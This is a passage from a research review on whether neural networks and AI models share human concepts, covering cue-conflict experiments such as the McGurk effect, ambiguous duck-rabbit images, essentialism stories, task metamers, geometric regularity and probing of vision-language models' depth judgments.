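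Matching the human average also doesn't show that a model captures the variation between people. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) tested 307 people on nine clips in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers*. Some never experienced the illusion and others always did, and earlier work had found that a person's susceptibility stays fairly stable for a year or more. So when each person answers only once, much of the apparent noise comes from lasting differences between people. A model that fuses half the time matches the human average but may not resemble many people.

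Ma and colleagues' variants also differed widely, giving answers other than "ba" between 38% and 85% of the time, while people ranged from 0% to 100%. The two ranges are hard to compare because the spread among the variants depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add.

How often the illusion occurs varies almost as much between clips as between people. In Magnotti and colleagues' study, the weakest clip produced the illusion 14% of the time and the strongest 83%, and the same woman recorded both the weakest and the second strongest. A network could therefore match the average human fusion rate but fuse on different clips than people do. The figures from Ma and colleagues are averages over all eight talkers, so they don't show whether this happened. Portillo López could have compared each person's answer with the network's answer to the same clip, but there would have been fewer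 than two people per clip.

### Learning to rely on the lips

Where the illusion comes from matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If a network develops it without training on mismatched voices and faces, the shared behaviour more likely comes from learning about ordinary speech. Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested this with real words. For example, they combined the sound of "mail" with a video of "deal", for which the fused word is "nail". They checked whether each network's internal response to the clip was closest to its responses to the heard, seen or fused word.

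Fused answers appeared even in networks trained only on matching sound and video. (AV-HuBERT was not one of these, because its training replaces some stretches of video with unrelated ones.) Every type of network gave more fused and seen answers after training on noisy speech than after training on clean speech. This resembles reliability weighting, but the test clips had clear sound, so a network that relied on the lips was applying a weight it had learned from noise in training instead of adjusting to the sound quality of each clip.

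Grasse and Tata then trained one small network at six levels of background chatter. Fused and seen answers became more common as the chatter increased, until it was about three times as powerful as the speech. When the chatter was at least ten times as powerful, the network always chose the heard word, although it still classified at least 95% of ordinary clips correctly. Reliability weighting predicts the opposite, and Grasse and Tata have no explanation for this result.

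They also tested 14 people, who chose the fused word more often than any network did. But the people also chose it in 74.4% of trials when they heard the sound without video, so lip movements may have had little to do with most of their "McGurk" answers for these recordings. Without the sound-only test, the gap between people and networks would have looked like a difference in how they combine cues.

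### Sounds between two categories

A sound can also be ambiguous on its own, and listeners then use the sounds around it to identify it. English words can begin with "tr" or "sl" but not normally with "tl" or "sr". Massaro and Cohen showed decades ago that people tend to hear a consonant halfway between L and R as R after a "t" and as L after an "s".

de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, repeated the experiment on wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns first from unlabelled recordings and then from transcripts. They morphed "lih" into "rih" in eleven steps, numbered 0 to 10, and put a consonant in front. The network began to favour R at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s". Changing the first consonant was therefore worth about two steps of sound, in the same way that an elephant's skin can be worth 20 steps of outline.

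A version trained on recordings alone showed a smaller shift, while an untrained network and one trained on non-speech sounds showed no clear shift. The preference therefore came from training on English speech. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested no people on their new syllables, so their results can be compared with those of Massaro and Cohen's listeners only in the direction of the effect, not its size. The match is also weak evidence for natural abstractions, because the preference reflects a convention of English and other languages have words that begin with "tl".

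*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) compared the influence of nearby sounds with that of meaning. In fast speech, "clean pan" often comes out as "cleam pan", because the lips are already closing for the "p". Listeners usually hear "clean" anyway. They are less likely to hear "clean" in "cleam spoon", where the lips don't close for the next sound, "s".

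wav2vec 2.0 had the same tendency. It restored the original consonant more often when the next sound explained the change, but it also did so about 40% of the time when the next sound didn't. One likely reason is that "cleam" isn't a word, so the network could correct it from its knowledge of English vocabulary. It had not simply memorized pairs of words. It correctly wrote "mad brother", a pair that never occurs in its transcripts, but wrote "greak match" for a mispronounced "great match", which occurs 43 times.

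Vocabulary can't show whether the speaker of "a quick rum picks you up" meant "rum" or "run", because both are words. The network usually wrote "rum". Pouw and colleagues then put another sentence in front, "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity." In an earlier experiment with 83 people, a sentence like this had made listeners consider "run" as well, but only where the next sound could explain a change from "n" to "m". It didn't help the network, which gave the intended consonant an average probability of 0.17 without a helpful sentence and 0.14 with one. In a brief check, the earlier sentence didn't affect OpenAI's Whisper, which predicts text one piece at a time, either.

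The sizes of the effects aren't comparable because the people and the network, wav2vec 2.0, did different tasks. The researchers measured how quickly people decided whether a string of letters on a screen was a real word, while the network transcribed the recording. But the difference in tasks can't easily explain why the earlier sentence had no effect on the network's probabilities. A better explanation is that the network learned to predict short stretches of sound and single letters, which rarely requires remembering the previous sentence. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could fairly call the network a narrow system. The same test on a general-purpose voice assistant would be more informative.

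### Pictures between a duck and a rabbit

Psychologists have long used a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made a graded series of such pictures with Stable Diffusion. The generator turns a description into a list of numbers, $e$, before it draws. Hu and colleagues mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

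$$e(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{duck}}+\alpha\,e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

They used five mixtures, from $\alpha=0.3$ to $\alpha=0.7$, and six settings for how closely the generator follows the description. With ten pictures for each combination, this made 300 pictures. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers judged the same pictures, and Hu and colleagues turned their probabilities into simulated choices. They fitted a psychometric function to every observer. At a middle setting of the generator, the results included the following:

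| Observer | Mixture at which "rabbit" reaches 50% | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 8.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.432 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 7.9 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 7.2 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 7.2 |

All the classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did. For a mixture of 0.45, these curves imply that people would say "rabbit" about a third of the time and ResNet-50 about 70% of the time. CORnet-S, the network designed to resemble the primate visual system, differed most from people at this mixture. AlexNet misidentified one of the 120 unmixed pictures, and the other seven classifiers identified them all correctly.

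Part of the shift may come from the labels. People chose between the words "duck" and "rabbit", but the classifiers' score for "duck" came from only two ImageNet labels, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". A picture that looked vaguely like another kind of duck might have added little to that score. When the animals were an elephant and a rabbit, the shift was smaller for most classifiers, and AlexNet leaned towards "elephant".

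The slopes are harder to interpret. The classifiers' steeper curves suggest that they distinguished the mixtures more sharply than people did, but a classifier's slope also depends on how extreme its probabilities are, just as a language model's slope depends on the temperature. Most of the published slopes lie above their own confidence intervals, so the exact values may be unreliable. Judging by the intervals, most classifiers still have steeper slopes than people when the generator follows the description most closely.

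The human curve is an average, so 50% "rabbit" could mean that every viewer was undecided, or that half were sure of "rabbit" and half were sure of the other answer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) examined this kind of disagreement by generating images on the boundaries between networks' categories and collecting 116,715 judgments of them from 246 people. People often disagreed about these images, so what is ambiguous to a network tends to divide people too. This agreement between networks and people is more detailed than a matching average because it concerns particular images.

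### Accuracy and human-like errors

Researchers can also test whether people and models fail on the same items. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) did this for 45 models, including many general-purpose assistants. Their tasks were based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate parts as wholes. In one task, the models named the objects in 80 black silhouettes from Geirhos and colleagues' study, for which ten people's answers were already available. Athreya and Malladi measured error consistency, which is zero when two observers' errors overlap only by chance.

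| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 (average pair) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |

Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were at least as consistent with people as people were with one another. These results show that current assistants can recognize an object from its outline alone, but they don't show which cue the assistants would follow when cues conflict. Athreya and Malladi had ResNet-50 learn the categories from other silhouettes before testing it, so its good score doesn't contradict the earlier finding that such networks are bad at recognizing silhouettes.

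The human average is a demanding standard, since many people don't reach it either. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. By that measure, 34 of the 45 models, including ResNet-50, are within the human range, so most models make errors like some person's, though not like a typical person's. The order of the leading models is also uncertain because there were only 80 images.

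A model that responds like people on one task may not do so on another. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but when it had to pick the odd one out of three objects, it agreed with people's usual choice only 40% of the time. Always picking the object in the same position would have agreed 39% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5.5, agreed 56% of the time.

Judging distance in a photograph gives more detailed errors, because an estimate can be too high or too low by any amount. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared estimates from about 3,600 people and 69 networks of the distance from the camera to 16 points in each of 1,306 scenes, half of them streets and half rooms.

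People and networks would agree to some extent simply because both are roughly right. Kubota and Fukiage removed this shared part with a partial correlation. If $r_{hm}$ is the correlation between the human and model estimates, and $r_{hd}$ and $r_{md}$ are their correlations with the true distance, then

$$r_{hm\cdot d}=\frac{r_{hm}-r_{hd}\,r_{md}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hd}^2)(1-r_{md}^2)}}$$

Suppose the person's and the model's responses each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true distance and 0.85 with each other. The partial correlation between their responses, controlling for the true distance, is only 0.21, so their errors have little in common despite the high overall correlation.

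Human errors were highly consistent. When Kubota and Fukiage split the participants into random halves, the partial correlation between the halves, adjusted for their smaller size, was 0.94 for streets and 0.96 for rooms. They had excluded about one person in six, mostly for disagreeing with the rest, which makes people look more alike than they are. Most networks made errors somewhat like people's, but no network matched people nearly as closely as the two halves matched each other. For instance, people tended to judge points low in the picture to be nearer than they were, and the networks reproduced this less consistently.

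The most human-like networks had middling accuracy. The most accurate ones, despite different designs and training methods, made errors similar to one another's but different from people's. This is evidence against treating convergence among models as a sign that they share human concepts.

The convergence may not be very general either. Two networks that made similar errors on street scenes often made different ones on indoor scenes, and a network's similarity to people on street scenes correlated only 0.28 with its similarity to people on indoor scenes. If the networks had found one natural way to estimate depth, their errors should have stayed similar when the type of scene changed.

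## Conflicts between an abstract rule and surface features

Outline and fur are visible cues. People also classify things by facts they can't see, such as an animal's parentage, and by rules that can't be checked by looking at any single part, such as symmetry. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts like these, so researchers also need experiments in which a concept or rule conflicts with the surface features that usually accompany it.

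### An animal made to look like another

Frank Keil, a developmental psychologist, published a well-known experiment with this kind of conflict in 1989. Children heard about a raccoon whose fur someone had dyed black with a white stripe before putting a sac of smelly stuff under its tail. The children then saw a picture of a skunk, heard that the raccoon now looked like this, and said what the animal was. Other stories were about artifacts. JoVE, which publishes videos of experiments, describes one in which a tyre becomes a shoe.

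One kindergartner said that a raccoon made to look like a skunk was a skunk because "it looks like a skunk, it smells like a skunk". *Childhood Essentialism*, a review by Gelman (2025), reports that by age seven or eight, children say a raccoon can't turn into a skunk. They reject larger changes earlier, saying at four or five that a porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine.

People treat artifacts differently. The textbook chapter *5.4 Knowledge* reports that people agree a coffeepot rebuilt to look and work like a bird feeder is now a bird feeder. A model that shared these concepts would name the new object here, so it couldn't pass by always naming the original one.

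Gelman attributes the answers about animals to essentialism, the intuitive belief that some categories have a hidden reality beneath their appearance, and calls this belief a cognitive bias. The members of a species don't all share an identical inner property, and biologists define species by which populations interbreed. But the altered raccoon is still a raccoon by that definition too, so a model that gives the human answer may not be relying on essentialism.

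Whether children follow appearance also depends on whether an adult names the category for them. When young children have to sort an ambiguous item themselves, they usually go by features such as shape. But if an adult tells them that a flamingo and a blackbird are both birds, they expect the blackbird to share a newly learned property with the flamingo, even when they are also shown a bat that looks more like the blackbird. An experimenter who gives a model the category name has therefore already done the sorting, which is the part children find hard.

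### Language models and the transformation stories

In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave stories from Keil and other psychologists to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. They collected 50 answers for each version of a story and counted how many matched the answer most people had given. On Keil's stories, GPT-3 matched people 49% of the time and BLOOM 42%. GPT-3's best result, 91%, was on stories in which an animal came to look and act like another species and people accepted that it had changed species. A model that only followed the surface description would also do well on those stories.

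The researchers then wrote new stories that set a thing's appearance against its purpose. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it helps decompose organic matter instead of producing eggs. A newer version of GPT-3 relied mostly on purpose. Changing the purpose added about 0.80 to the probability that the model would name the new thing, while changing the appearance added only 0.11. For BLOOM, the effects were 0.15 and 0.06. In a similar experiment, GPT-3 also gave more weight to what a thing was made of than to its appearance.

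Zhang and colleagues suggest that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs. Their new stories are weak evidence for this because they emphasized purpose more than appearance. Each story described purpose in two sentences, one denying that the thing served one purpose and one asserting that it served the other, but mentioned appearance only once. The researchers got the purposes by asking GPT-3 what a chicken is for. Appearance is also a much weaker cue for a text model that only reads the words "looked like a chicken" than for a child looking at a picture of a skunk.

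Researchers have also used language models to study how people extend a property from one category to another. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) found that four models were more likely to extend a property from a category to its members than to things outside it, but that they were also more likely to extend it to things that resembled the category. People are influenced by similarity too, so a model that relied only on category membership would be less humanlike.

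A harder test uses evidence that seems to strengthen a conclusion but weakens it. If flies have some unfamiliar property, bees may well have it too. If orangutans also have it, the property probably isn't specific to insects, so people can become less confident that bees have it, even though they have more examples. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with people on eleven patterns of generalization, including this one. GPT-4 reproduced most of them well, but not this drop in confidence.

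### Task metamers

All these experiments use concepts that the models have read about. An experimenter can avoid this by hiding a rule in a new game, but a player can often do well by learning the rule's statistical side effects instead of the rule itself. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced task metamers to separate these two kinds of learning. A task metamer has nearly the same statistics as a task built from a rule, but it wasn't built from the rule. (In colour vision, metamers are lights that look the same but have different mixtures of wavelengths.)

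The game board has 49 tiles, all covered at the start except one red tile. Each click reveals another tile as red or blue, and the player tries to find all the red tiles while revealing as few blue ones as possible. On a rule board, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern, or a shape and its copy. A player who knows the rule can work out where some of the remaining red tiles must be.

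Kumar and colleagues made the metamers in three steps:

1. They trained a small network to predict the colour of any one tile from the other 48, using boards that followed the rule.
2. They started with a board of random colours, covered one tile, and recoloured it at random according to the probability the network gave for red.
3. They did this for every tile in turn, and repeated the whole sweep 20 times.

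The resulting metamer boards matched the rule boards in the balance of red and blue tiles and, with a few exceptions, in how often neighbouring pairs and triples had the same colour. But a near-rectangle on a metamer board might lack a corner. Because the design removes the rule and keeps the statistics, it is closer to the removal experiments on photographs than to a cue conflict.

Eight hundred people each played 24 boards of one kind, without practice. The networks trained for millions of games and then played boards they hadn't seen. Kumar and colleagues scored both against a simple strategy of clicking at random next to known red tiles. Converting their test statistics into standard deviations gives the average advantage on rule boards:

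| Player | Advantage on rule boards over metamers |
|---|---|
| People | +0.98 |
| Recurrent network | −0.63 |
| Episodic planning network | −0.65 |
| Transformer | −1.15 |
| CoRelNet (designed to compare its inputs) | −0.45 |

People did better on boards with a rule than on metamers, which had none, and the reverse was true for all four kinds of network. People beat the recurrent network on rule boards overall. The recurrent network beat people on the metamers of seven of the eight rules, so its poor results on rule boards didn't come from a general lack of ability.

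In a follow-up, people and the network chose the next tile on the same half-finished boards. On a symmetrical board, most people clicked a tile that had to be red by symmetry, while the network tended to click one that had to be blue. On a board with a shape and its copy, every person clicked near where the copy had to be, but the network didn't. These choices are better evidence than the average scores because they show whether the players followed the rule.

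Some networks trained only on rule boards did better on metamers, which they had never seen. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the statistics that accompany a rule instead of the rule. There were exceptions. The recurrent network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses, and people did not do significantly better with symmetry.

The metamers may favour networks for another reason. A neural network generated them, so they may contain patterns that neural networks learn easily, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. People had known about rectangles and pyramids since childhood, so their advantage could come from recognizing familiar patterns rather than from a greater ability to discover rules. Testing rules that are simple but unfamiliar to people would help separate these explanations.

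A second study used people's own expectations instead of rules chosen by the experimenters. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), people saw a board of 16 tiles with one covered and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the board with that guess filled in and a different tile covered. Over many guesses, the boards came to reflect what people regard as simple. People did better on these boards than on statistically matched controls, but a network trained on these boards still did better on the controls.

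The researchers then trained the network to also predict a numerical code for a description of each board. When people had written the descriptions, the network became better at the human boards and worse at the controls, as people are. Descriptions that only listed the position of every red tile helped less. Short computer programs had a similar effect to the human descriptions if they could reuse larger building blocks. Human language therefore seems to help a network learn human abstractions. This is useful for engineers, but it adds to the doubt about agreement between people and models trained on human data.

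### New categories with two predictive features

Experimenters can also teach a new category that two features both predict during training, then separate those features at test. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) did this with people and convolutional networks. For example, an invented object's overall shape might predict its category, and so might a small coloured patch in a certain position.

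People learned the shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when another feature was a better predictor. They generally learned only one feature, and without a global feature such as shape they often failed to learn the categories. The networks relied more on the other features than on shape, and increasingly so as those features became more predictive. Even a network that the researchers first trained to rely on shape, and whose early layers they then froze, showed this pattern.

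Malhotra and colleagues conclude that a network's preference for shape comes from the statistics of whatever it is learning, whereas a person's comes from how they already see and think. An ideal observer with no prior expectations would have followed the better predictor, so the networks in this experiment came closer to the ideal than people did. A high shape bias on photographs therefore doesn't show that a network will rely on shape when it learns something new.

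General-purpose models can learn a new category from a few examples in a prompt. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) photographed toy geometric objects and gave them invented names. A green cube might be a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep". They asked Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o models about a yellow cube, which has the shape of one category and the colour of the other. All three tended to classify it by shape, and did so more when given photographs than when given written descriptions.

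The models were less consistent when the task didn't mention categories. When asked which of several objects was the odd one out, Gemini again relied more on shape with photographs than with text, but Claude relied on it more with text. Models were also more likely to go by shape when a description mentioned shape first ("shape cube and color red") than when it mentioned color first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the first feature as more important because people often mention the most useful information first. That would be a reasonable inference about a speaker, but it means that a description isn't a neutral measure of which feature a model prefers.

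A preference for shape over colour is also easier to find than one for shape over texture. Tartaglini and colleagues cite 2017 work in which ordinary convolutional networks already sorted new objects by shape rather than colour. So the results with toy objects can't show whether these models would choose shape over a material such as fur or metal.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested a wider range of changes and compared models with people. They generated pictures of 90 objects: 30 familiar ones, 30 mixtures such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 unlike anything real. Each had an invented name. They altered each object in up to 20 steps, for example by adding parts, removing parts, bending its shape or changing its texture. Thirty people and five vision-language models saw an original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7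 whether both could have the same name.

People and models both lowered their ratings most for added or missing parts and changes of shape, and much less for changes of texture. Their ratings correlated at about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of change. But the models were much more likely to keep using the name. After ten steps of bending the shape or removing parts, the average human rating was below 3, while most models' average ratings were still between 4 and 6.

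A tendency to say yes may explain part of this gap. When shown two completely different objects, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, still agreed 30% of the time that both could have the same name. A correlation doesn't reveal such a tendency, because it stays the same when two points are added to every rating.

By the last step, people also rated the invented objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues connect this to Keil's work, suggesting that people may think a changed chair is still a chair underneath, whereas models track visual similarity. A simpler possibility is that the familiar objects changed less, since the researchers noticed that their image generator had more difficulty altering them than the invented ones. They would need to match the size of the changes before attributing the difference to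 a belief in hidden essences.

### Geometric rules in monkeys, people and networks

An observer can recognize a square by properties such as equal sides, right angles and several axes of symmetry, or by its resemblance to other squares. In an earlier study by Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, people found the odd shape among six quadrilaterals more easily when the shapes were regular, but baboons did not. One explanation was that only humans have a symbolic code for properties such as parallel sides.

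In *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) challenged this by fitting cue weights. They reanalysed the odd-shape data and ran a second task, in which observers saw a sample shape and then picked its match from two choices. The main comparison included 58 American preschoolers and 79 adults from the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, according to Live Science's *Monkeys have a basic intuition for geometry, study suggests*.

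For each pair of shapes, Li and colleagues calculated how different the two were in the early and late layers of a vision network, and how different they were on a list of geometric properties. They then estimated how strongly each kind of difference influenced the choices. The early layer contributed little or nothing useful. The weights for the other two were:

| Task and group | Late visual layer | Geometric properties |
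|---|---|---|
| Odd shape: Himba adults (Namibia) | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Odd shape: preschoolers | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Odd shape: baboons | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Matching: Tsimane adults | 3.77 | 0.51 |
| Matching: preschoolers | 2.95 | 0.89 |
| Matching: monkeys | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Matching, rotated shapes: monkeys | 3.85 | 1.40 |

Geometric properties influenced both monkeys and people, which is hard to reconcile with a uniquely human code. Adults gave these properties more weight than any other group did in the odd-shape task, but no more than the monkeys did in the matching task.

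The weight on geometric properties may not reflect a symbolic code. Parallel sides stay parallel when a shape is rotated, but the network's late layer responds differently to the rotated shape. An observer who simply recognizes rotated shapes will therefore seem to use geometric properties. When Li and colleagues turned all the shapes upright before giving them to the network, the network's weights in the odd-shape task closely followed those for geometric properties, at 1.32 for adults, 0.72 for preschoolers and 0.50 for baboons. A small influence of geometric properties remained in every group.

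Li and colleagues also argue that rotation makes monkeys rely more on geometric properties, because the weight for those properties rose from 0.50 to 1.40. But the weight for the late visual layer rose even more, so the geometric share of the two weights combined fell from about 40% to 27%. All the weights in such a model grow when an observer chooses more consistently, so the increase may largely be due to the monkeys choosing more consistently on the rotated task.

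*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) extends the matching task to over 200 pretrained networks, alongside macaques, Tsimane adults, and American adults and children. At three increasing levels of abstraction, observers match pictures by visual and semantic similarity, then shapes by their regularity, and finally items by the relations among them. As the task became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the monkeys differed more from those of human adults. The researchers propose that networks that fail to behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution.

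A shared failure isn't enough to support that conclusion, since monkeys and networks could differ from human adults in different ways. The team also found that the networks' internal responses shared a structure with every human group, and took this as a sign of a shared strategy. But observers who use different cues can also have similar internal responses, so the choices are better evidence of strategy here.

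*Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), another report on the same comparison, found that larger networks sometimes did better on shapes and relations, but that size could make their judgments of semantic similarity less human. Pajot (2025), in *Which Neural Networks best model human shape perception*, found that the amount of training data mattered most, and that both convolutional networks and vision transformers could come to resemble people. In *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023), a smaller network behaved like the monkeys on the odd-shape task until it was trained further on geometric shapes, after which it matched people. These results suggest that neural networks can probably learn geometric regularities, but they don't settle whether networks do so without being steered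 towards them.

### Grammar against surface patterns

The same kind of experiment works with sentences as with invented objects. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues published the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, 20 tasks that each pair a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one task, the training sentences whose main verb ends in "-ing" are also the ones that contain the word "the". A model can learn to sort them by checking the form of the main verb or by looking for "the". It is then tested on new sentences that have only one of the two features, and how it sorts them shows which feature it learned.

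Warstadt and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. The models needed little text to represent the grammatical features, but only the public version regularly relied on them over surface features. AlexNet similarly represented shape but classified images by texture. For RoBERTa, more data narrowed the gap between the features it represented and those it relied on, though 30 billion words is far more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

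People who speak different languages also resolve conflicts within a sentence differently. In the ungrammatical sentence "The pencils kicks the cow", English word order suggests that the pencils did the kicking, but the singular verb and the fact that cows are alive suggest that the cow did. In 1984, MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl gave sentences like this to speakers of English, German and Italian and asked who had performed the action. English speakers relied overwhelmingly on word order and Italian speakers on agreement between noun and verb. German speakers used both agreement and whether the noun was alive.

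All three groups have the concept of someone performing an action, so people can share a concept and still weigh the evidence for it very differently. The differences make sense because word order varies more in Italian than in English, which makes it a less reliable cue. A language model that weighs the cues differently from an English speaker may likewise have learned from a different mixture of languages. Researchers could test this by giving the same model equivalent sentences in each language and checking whether its weighting of the cues changes as people's does.

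### When the answer is already published

Keil's raccoon appears in textbooks and reviews, usually with the correct answer, so a language model may say "raccoon" because it has read about the experiment. Google's language model LaMDA showed this kind of familiarity in pilot work for *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), citing the original papers while answering questions from them. Alison Gopnik's experiments on causal reasoning used the word "blicket" because no child would have heard it, but the word is now common in the research literature, so *Comparing Machines and Children* replaced it with "zerpda". The paper also changed the names, objects and colours in the other tasks.

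Such changes don't hide the structure of an experiment. A model could still recognize a story about an animal painted to look like another. Researchers have long used "dax" to study how children learn words, so a model may associate it with tests in which children choose shape. Allen and colleagues used new photographs, so models couldn't have seen the objects before, but they could still recognize the type of test. Kumar and colleagues' tile game avoids the problem more completely, because their networks weren't trained on any text.

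A model that has seen an experiment in training may still not give the published answer. GPT-3 agreed with people on only about half of Keil's stories, although descriptions of them had been in print for decades. A high score from a recent model would be harder to interpret, because the model could have remembered the answer or worked it out.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by changing a story so that the published answer becomes wrong. Suppose an animal was born to two skunks, was made to look like a raccoon by an operation, and later had a stripe painted on. Someone who follows parentage would now say "skunk", while a model repeating the published answer would still say "raccoon". Researchers could give the same story to children and adults to check that people still follow parentage.

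## Conflicts combined with a look inside the model

When a model gives the wrong answer in a cue conflict, it may lack the information needed for the right answer, or it may have that information but follow another cue. Researchers can't tell which is true from its answers alone, but they can record a neural network's internal activity while it processes a picture, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

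### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network turns its input into long lists of numbers, known as activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on these numbers. To find out whether a layer carries information about which of two objects is closer, the experimenter collects activations $h$ for many pictures with known answers, and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

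$$w^{\top}h+b$$

positive when the first object is closer and negative when the second one is. If the formula also works on new pictures, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

The experimenter trains the probe on the right answers, so it may pick up information that the network itself does not use. AlexNet, for example, represented shape but usually answered by texture. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) trained small probes on 20 vision models for six cues that people use to judge depth, including size and closeness to the horizon. Newer and larger models generally did better, though none did well on all six cues. These results show that the models carry information about human depth cues, but not which cues affect their decisions.

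To test whether a network uses information, the experimenter has to alter the network's activations. One method copies in activations from a run on a different input, another sets some activations to zero, and a third adds a fixed list of numbers to push them in a chosen direction. If the answer changes, the altered activations had some influence on it.

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a successful intervention can mislead. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object in a picture was above or below another. The model was right 58.5% of the time, while a probe was right 94.1% of the time. Strengthening the signal that the probe had found raised the model's accuracy to 79%, which seemed to show that the model had information it had not been using. But when the researchers replaced every picture with a plain grey image, the model scored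 59.6% and strengthening the signal helped almost as much, so neither the answers nor the improvement had depended on the picture.

Liao and colleagues think the probe was detecting the model's tendency to answer "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because giving the same answer every time would be right for at most 69% of the questions. The probe may also have used the objects' names, since a lamp is usually above a table, or something in the picture that the model didn't use. Running the probe on grey images would help separate these possibilities.

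### Which object is closer?

Zou and Marttinen (2026) combined a cue conflict with both methods in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*. They asked eleven vision-language models from five families which of two objects was closer to the camera. Nearer objects tend to look larger and appear lower in a photograph. In their indoor photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, and the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

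They also rendered scenes with two simple shapes in a room, between 2.5 and 7 metres from the camera. There were 500 scenes in each of four conditions:

- *Consistent:* the closer object looks larger and appears lower.
- *Size conflict:* the closer object looks smaller, and both appear at the same height.
- *Height conflict:* the closer object appears higher, and both look the same size.
- *Decorrelated:* neither size nor height predicts which object is closer.

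Fog, lighting, the floor and the walls still gave valid information about depth. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94.4% of the consistent scenes, 50.2% of the size conflicts and 42.8% of the height conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% in consistent scenes to 7.4% when height was misleading, so it followed height almost every time. Misleading height lowered accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models. An ideal observer trained on these photographs would also give height more weight, because height is the more reliable cue.

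Zou and Marttinen then looked for the correct order inside the models. A vision-language model handles an image as a sequence of tokens, each covering a small patch. They averaged the activations over the tokens of object A to get $c_A$, did the same for object B to get $c_B$, and trained a probe on the difference. They used the decorrelated scenes for this, so the probe couldn't succeed by size or height alone. The probe's weights gave them a direction $v$, and with it a single number for each new scene:

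$$z=v^{\top}(c_A-c_B)$$

A positive $z$ means that A is closer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, $z$ gave the correct order in 99.0% of the height-conflict scenes, but the model answered correctly in only 42.8%. So in more than half of the scenes, the model gave the wrong answer even though the correct order was present in its activations.

This reading depended on the picture. It was right 63% of the time with a grey image and 49% of the time with a picture of a different scene. On photographs, the probe did as well with object combinations missing from its training (84.4%) as it did overall (84.5%), so it had not simply learned that cups are usually closer than sofas.

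To test whether the depth signal could influence the answer, Zou and Marttinen strengthened it in an early layer. They added one vector to the tokens of object A and subtracted the same vector from the tokens of object B:

$$\text{A: } +\alpha\,m\,\text{sign}(z)\,v\qquad\text{B: } -\alpha\,m\,\text{sign}(z)\,v$$

Here $m$ is the average length of a token's activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The direction of the push comes from $z$, so nobody gave the model the answer for that scene. Accuracy in the height conflicts rose from 42.8% to 71.4%.

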